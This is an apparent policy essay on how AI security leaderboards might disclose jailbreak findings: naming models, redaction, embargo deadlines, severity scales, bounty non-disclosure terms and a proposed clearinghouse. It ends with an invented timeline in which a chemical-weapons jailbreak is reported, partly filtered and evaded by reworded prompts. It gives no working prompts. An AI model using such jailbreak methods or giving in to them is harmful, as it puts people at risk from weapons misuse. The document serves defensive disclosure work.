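FAR.AI names every model it ranks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. That comparison shows whether the safeguards improved, but not whether a competitor's are better.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) named the four platforms it covertly tested but identified their individual results only by the letters A to D, so readers know that all four are breakable but not which was weakest.

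That hurts buyers and regulators a lot. If one of the four platforms was much weaker than the rest, a government agency choosing at random still has a one-in-four chance of picking it, the same as before the tests. A regulator that wants an explanation for platform C's results doesn't know which company to ask. No one outside GAO can tell from a later test whether platform C has improved.

Anonymity hinders attackers less than buyers. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can try the same few prompts on all four in an afternoon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers, so a buyer who did this would be breaking the rules. They add that the legal protections developers offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

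There are still reasons to withhold names. A few attempts on each platform can show that all of them are breakable without showing reliably which is weakest, and a ranking based on so little could damage the wrong company. Developers may also give testers earlier and deeper access if the results stay private, but then nobody else can check the work. Kaiyom and colleagues made this complaint about the private tests that groups such as METR and Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

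Gray Swan hides models' names during its competitions, which makes the test fairer, and publishes them afterwards, so readers lose nothing. After the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, with 11.4%.

A publisher can also list models in groups instead of ranking them. The four models FAR.AI ranked fell into two groups. If it had listed Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together as "easily broken", buyers would have learned nearly everything they needed, and attackers wouldn't have known which of the two was easier to break. But no developer would have come last, so there would have been less embarrassment to prompt a fix.

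### How much of the attack to show

FAR.AI publishes its jailbreak counts, its graders' error rates, the general types of technique it used and two shortened transcripts, but leaves out operational details of successful attacks. Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted report before publication. They also offer it to government bodies, AI safety institutes and established security researchers, who must state their name, organisation and intended use.

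This arrangement lets some outsiders check the work without giving everyone the means to attack, but FAR.AI decides who counts as established. A researcher who has no institution, or who has criticised FAR.AI, can't appeal a refusal to an independent body. A publisher could reduce this problem by letting someone else handle the requests, or at least by reporting how many it refused and why.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a different reason, which is to keep them out of the data that developers use to train models. A model trained on the test items could score well without being any safer.

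The two kinds of secrecy should end at different times. FAR.AI's redactions are useful as long as the attacks still work on some widely available model, which could be indefinitely if the model is open-weight. Gray Swan needs to protect its test items only while it is using them. Once it retires a test, it could release the items that wouldn't help an attacker, so that others can judge whether they were sensible.

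Until then, outsiders can't check whether the attacks happen to suit one developer's filters, whether the requests are really dangerous, or whether the graders scored the answers correctly. FAR.AI measured its graders' errors, but its own staff did the checking. These doubts matter more when a publisher also sells testing to the companies it ranks.

Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with a private one of its own. Anyone can rerun the public tests, but developers can also train on them. If a model did very well on the public tests and badly on the private one, that would be reason to suspect its developer had trained for the public ones, but not proof, because the private test also uses different attacks.

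A publisher can keep its test set secret and still let auditors check it later. On the day of a test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the whole test set, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single letter of the file would produce a different hash, so an auditor who sees the file a year later can confirm that the publisher didn't alter it after seeing the results.

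The auditor can recheck a random sample of the publisher's verdicts instead of repeating the whole test. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, rechecking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are wrong, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance.

### How long to wait

Publishing a result immediately helps customers who are choosing a model that week, but gives the developer no time to fix the vulnerability before attackers read about it. Waiting for a fix avoids that risk but lets the developer delay publication indefinitely. A deadline, like the ones Google's Project Zero sets for software vendors, gives the developer time to work on a fix and limits the delay.

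FAR.AI gave developers little time before publication. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July 2026 and published on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days. Google had at most 30 days for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues describe the private copy as a chance for companies to correct facts and improve security, but don't mention a repair deadline. FAR.AI therefore probably named models that were still vulnerable and relied on its redactions to limit the harm.

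A ranking can publish the vulnerable model's name, the technique and the working prompt separately. Buyers need the name, while other developers and researchers can learn from a general description of the technique. Hardly anyone outside the affected companies needs the prompt. For a hosted model, a 30-day wait before publishing the name seems reasonable, because a developer can usually retrain a filter within weeks. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension, although it was under unusual pressure.

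Some developers will never reply to jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper got only an automated message when he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI. If the publisher waited for a reply before naming a model, developers could stay off the list by ignoring reports. The publisher should therefore name the model on the planned date and state how long the report has gone unanswered.

Whether to release the technique as well is a harder decision. Project Zero publishes the details of unpatched software flaws when its deadline passes, partly because defenders can use them. A chatbot's users can't do much with the details of a jailbreak, and the people it endangers may not use the chatbot at all. Releasing the technique would mostly harm these people, even though it was the developer who failed to respond. But if the technique will stay secret regardless, a developer that isn't embarrassed by its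 rank has little reason to meet the deadline. The publisher can add some pressure by privately giving the details to regulators and to businesses that build products on the model. Those businesses may also be able to add their own filters.

Waiting for a fix doesn't protect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But a short embargo gives companies that host the model time to add filters, and gives the developer time to change its next release. FAR.AI named the model and described the general method in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The case for waiting is even weaker when the attack is already public, as in *Security Stress Test*, where an old jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek's new model.

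One workable set of rules would be:

| Situation | Name the model | Describe the technique | Share the working prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer of a hosted model fixes it | After 30 days, marked as fixed | After 90 days | With vetted researchers only |
| The developer of a hosted model doesn't fix it | After 30 days, marked as open | When no version on sale is vulnerable, or after a year | With vetted researchers only |
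| The model is open-weight | After 14 days | In general terms, once hosted models resist it | With vetted researchers only |
| The attack is already public | At once | In general terms, at once | No need to repost it |

The one-year limit prevents one unresponsive developer from keeping a technique secret forever. It is a compromise, and a publisher might reasonably make an exception for an attack that gets dangerous biological instructions from a model still on sale. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, the publisher should warn people sooner, even if the table gives a later date.

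### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A publisher may want to wait longer before publishing a dangerous jailbreak than a trivial one, so it needs a way to tell them apart. Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic had published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working on the scale.

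The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only cybersecurity. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak gets points on four measures:

| Measure | What it asks | No points | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
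| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single software flaw | A wide range |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | A lot | Very little, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or as good as public |

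The total points set a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer couldn't fix the model soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another made it more dangerous. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, grading stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

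On the scale, a confidential technique gets no points for discoverability but would get full points once it was public. Releasing a technique because of its low score may therefore raise the score. Publishers should grade each jailbreak as if the details were already public.

The score also depends on other companies' models. If a competitor's widely available model already gives the same help, a jailbreak helps the attacker less and scores lower. This fairly measures the extra danger from one jailbreak, but if several developers have weak safeguards, each could describe its own jailbreaks as minor because the others' safeguards are just as bad. A ranking should therefore show both the severity score and how often jailbreak attempts succeed against the model.

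The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on the first measure, capability gain. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote on 26 June, while the model was offline, that the severity of the jailbreak was still contested. Anthropic later found in tests that less capable models could find the same software flaws. On that evidence, the technique might get zero for capability gain, and the grading would stop there. Officials who suspected that the technique could find harder flaws in other code would give it at least one point, and the other three measures would then count. The rule against lowering a score doesn't settle this disagreement, which is over the first score.

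This is why it matters that developers grade reports themselves, a practice Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, found a similar weakness in the companies' wider safety frameworks, which sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides.

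Developers have information that outsiders lack. They can check their records to see whether anyone has used a jailbreak, and they know which layer of their safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave sensibly propose that the developer grade each jailbreak first and an independent expert hear appeals. They also propose published rubrics and statistics on how often company leaders overrule the expert. A live ranking could also print the developer's grade beside the publisher's, so that readers could see which companies consistently grade low.

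The three measures that Ferreira reported for the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 scale resemble Anthropic's first three and don't include discoverability. A scale without discoverability would suit a ranking better, because publishing a jailbreak wouldn't by itself change its grade. A common scale would also make it harder for a company to choose the method that gives it the best grades. But the Forum represents the companies whose models would be graded, so its scale doesn't answer the objection about independence.

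### Why developers want confidentiality

The non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes are broad. OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed.

The companies have good reasons for some of this, even after a fix. The prompt may still work on another company's model, and the answers it produced may contain instructions that remain dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers.

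General information can be risky too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reporting on such tests may alert people to misuses of AI they hadn't considered. It proposes three tiers of disclosure, so that the public doesn't automatically get everything specialists do. This concern is stronger for a report describing a new route to a biological weapon than for a ranking showing that one chatbot refuses less often than another.

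The main dispute is over what happens after a fix. In software, researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months but could still privately warn other affected companies during that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the AI companies' agreements go further than safety requires and protect the companies' reputations. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug-bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it.

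The agreements cause a problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper found in September 2025 worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried. Someone who submitted such an attack to one company's bounty programme might not be allowed to warn the other two, because the terms don't clearly permit it.

A ranking's publisher has even more to lose, because a bounty programme's agreement might stop it from updating the ranking. It should notify the developer outside the programme, or get written permission before submitting a finding. A publisher that also tests unreleased models under contract, as FAR.AI does for OpenAI, should keep that work separate and base its public scores only on tests it is free to describe.

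### Who hears first

Only the developer can fix its hosted model, so it should hear about a jailbreak before the public does. Other developers whose models fail the same test should hear the same day. Otherwise the first company could fix its model and announce the jailbreak while the others were still exposed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also tell the relevant government bodies at the same time. A government institute can repeat the test, and a company will find the report harder to ignore. Quartz reported that Anthropic had promised designated government partners more early access to its most advanced models, so some officials may be well placed to judge a report. A developer does risk officials acting before it has a fix. According to CNAS, the US government restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

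Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of a leak would be about 6% with three recipients and 18% with ten. Most recipients don't need the full prompt. A regulator may need only the test results, while a company that hosts the model may need enough examples to build a filter.

Today the person who finds a jailbreak has to arrange all this alone. Meta, like Google and SpaceXAI, excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would:

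1. accept reports all year and check who is submitting them;
2. grade each one on a common scale, with help from outside specialists;
3. tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and set a limited embargo;
4. help the finder publish afterwards, pay a bounty, and report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

The statistics on repair times would be especially useful for judging live rankings, because they would cover developers' responses to private reports as well as public ones. With enough reports, researchers could see whether companies fix a model faster after it appears in a ranking.

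The proposed clearinghouse would depend on the companies it was supposed to check, because developers would fund the bounties and help write the grading scale. It would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an obvious target for thieves. A developer that ignores a researcher's email could ignore the clearinghouse too, unless the law, its customers or its competitors gave it a reason to respond.

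*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes similar arrangements: a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The proposal covers many kinds of flaw besides jailbreaks. A standard form would help developers reproduce jailbreaks, which they can't do without knowing the exact version of the model, its settings and the full conversation.

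Parts of such a system already exist. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC has long experience with embargoes involving many companies, but judging whether an answer about nerve agents is dangerous takes different expertise from judging a software flaw.

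Developers in the Frontier Model Forum also have their own channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, under an agreement that the Forum's *Publications* page dates to 28 March 2025. The channel could spread a fix quickly among members, but it doesn't give outside researchers anywhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use it.

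### One finding from discovery to publication

In this invented example, a publisher finds a jailbreak that gets three models to help with chemical weapons. Companies A and B each run a hosted model, and Company C has released an open-weight one.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Where it often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | A tester finds an attack that works on 7 of 8 chemistry requests to A's model. | The tester shares the prompt too widely or posts a screenshot. |
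| 8 January | The attack works on 61 of 72 requests (85%). A colleague checks the answers, and the team finds that B's and C's models fail too. | The first result was luck, or nobody tries the other models. |
| 12 January (day 0) | The publisher sends all three companies the prompt, the transcripts, a severity grade and the planned publication dates. It tells a government institute the same day. | A company has no suitable address, or offers only a bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement. |
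| 15 January (day 3) | A and C have replied. B has sent an automated message, so the publisher contacts B's safety staff directly and asks the institute to do the same. | The report sits in a general inbox. |
| 26 January (day 14) | The ranking names C's model. Two companies that host it have added filters. | The publisher waits for a fix that can't reach downloaded copies. |
| 29 January (day 17) | A installs a new filter. | A disputes the severity grade and sets its own schedule. |
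| 1 February (day 20) | In a re-test, the original prompt works on 1 of 72 requests, but 20 reworded versions work on 40% on average. | The publisher re-tests only the original and calls the model fixed. |
| 9 February (day 28) | After A retrains the filter, the reworded versions work on 4% of requests. The filter now blocks 3% of harmless chemistry questions, up from 2%. | Nobody checks the harmless questions. |
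| 11 February (day 30) | The ranking marks A's model as fixed and B's as open. | B asks for more time, and the publisher agrees without a repair plan. |
| 12 April (day 90) | B has released a new model that resists the attack, but still sells the old one. The publisher keeps the technique secret. | The publisher tests only the newest version. |
| 1 June (day 140) | B has withdrawn the old model. The publisher describes the technique in general terms and credits the tester. | The description is detailed enough for someone to rebuild the prompt. |

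The February re-test is the easiest step to get wrong. A's first filter stopped almost every copy of the original prompt, so A could truthfully have said it had blocked the reported attack. The publisher found the remaining problem only because it had prepared reworded versions that it hadn't sent to A. It should keep some of them secret even after the second re-test, or it will have nothing new to try on A's next model.

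The publisher also needs to decide which results to show for A in February. Showing both the January result and the current score, with their dates, rewards the repair and records how long it took. The current score alone would give A full credit but hide that the model was vulnerable for at least 24 days after the attack was discovered, while the January result alone would give A no credit for fixing the model before publication.

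B was still selling the old model three months after the private notice, but the dates don't show why B replaced it. B may have read the report and acted on it without replying, or it may have planned the new model all along, so the publisher shouldn't claim credit without asking B.

The working prompt stays private after 1 June because people still have copies of C's model. Vetted researchers can request it, and the publisher reviews the restriction once a year. If someone else posts the same prompt, the publisher can confirm that it works on C's model and tell the companies that host the model, but doesn't need to repeat the prompt.
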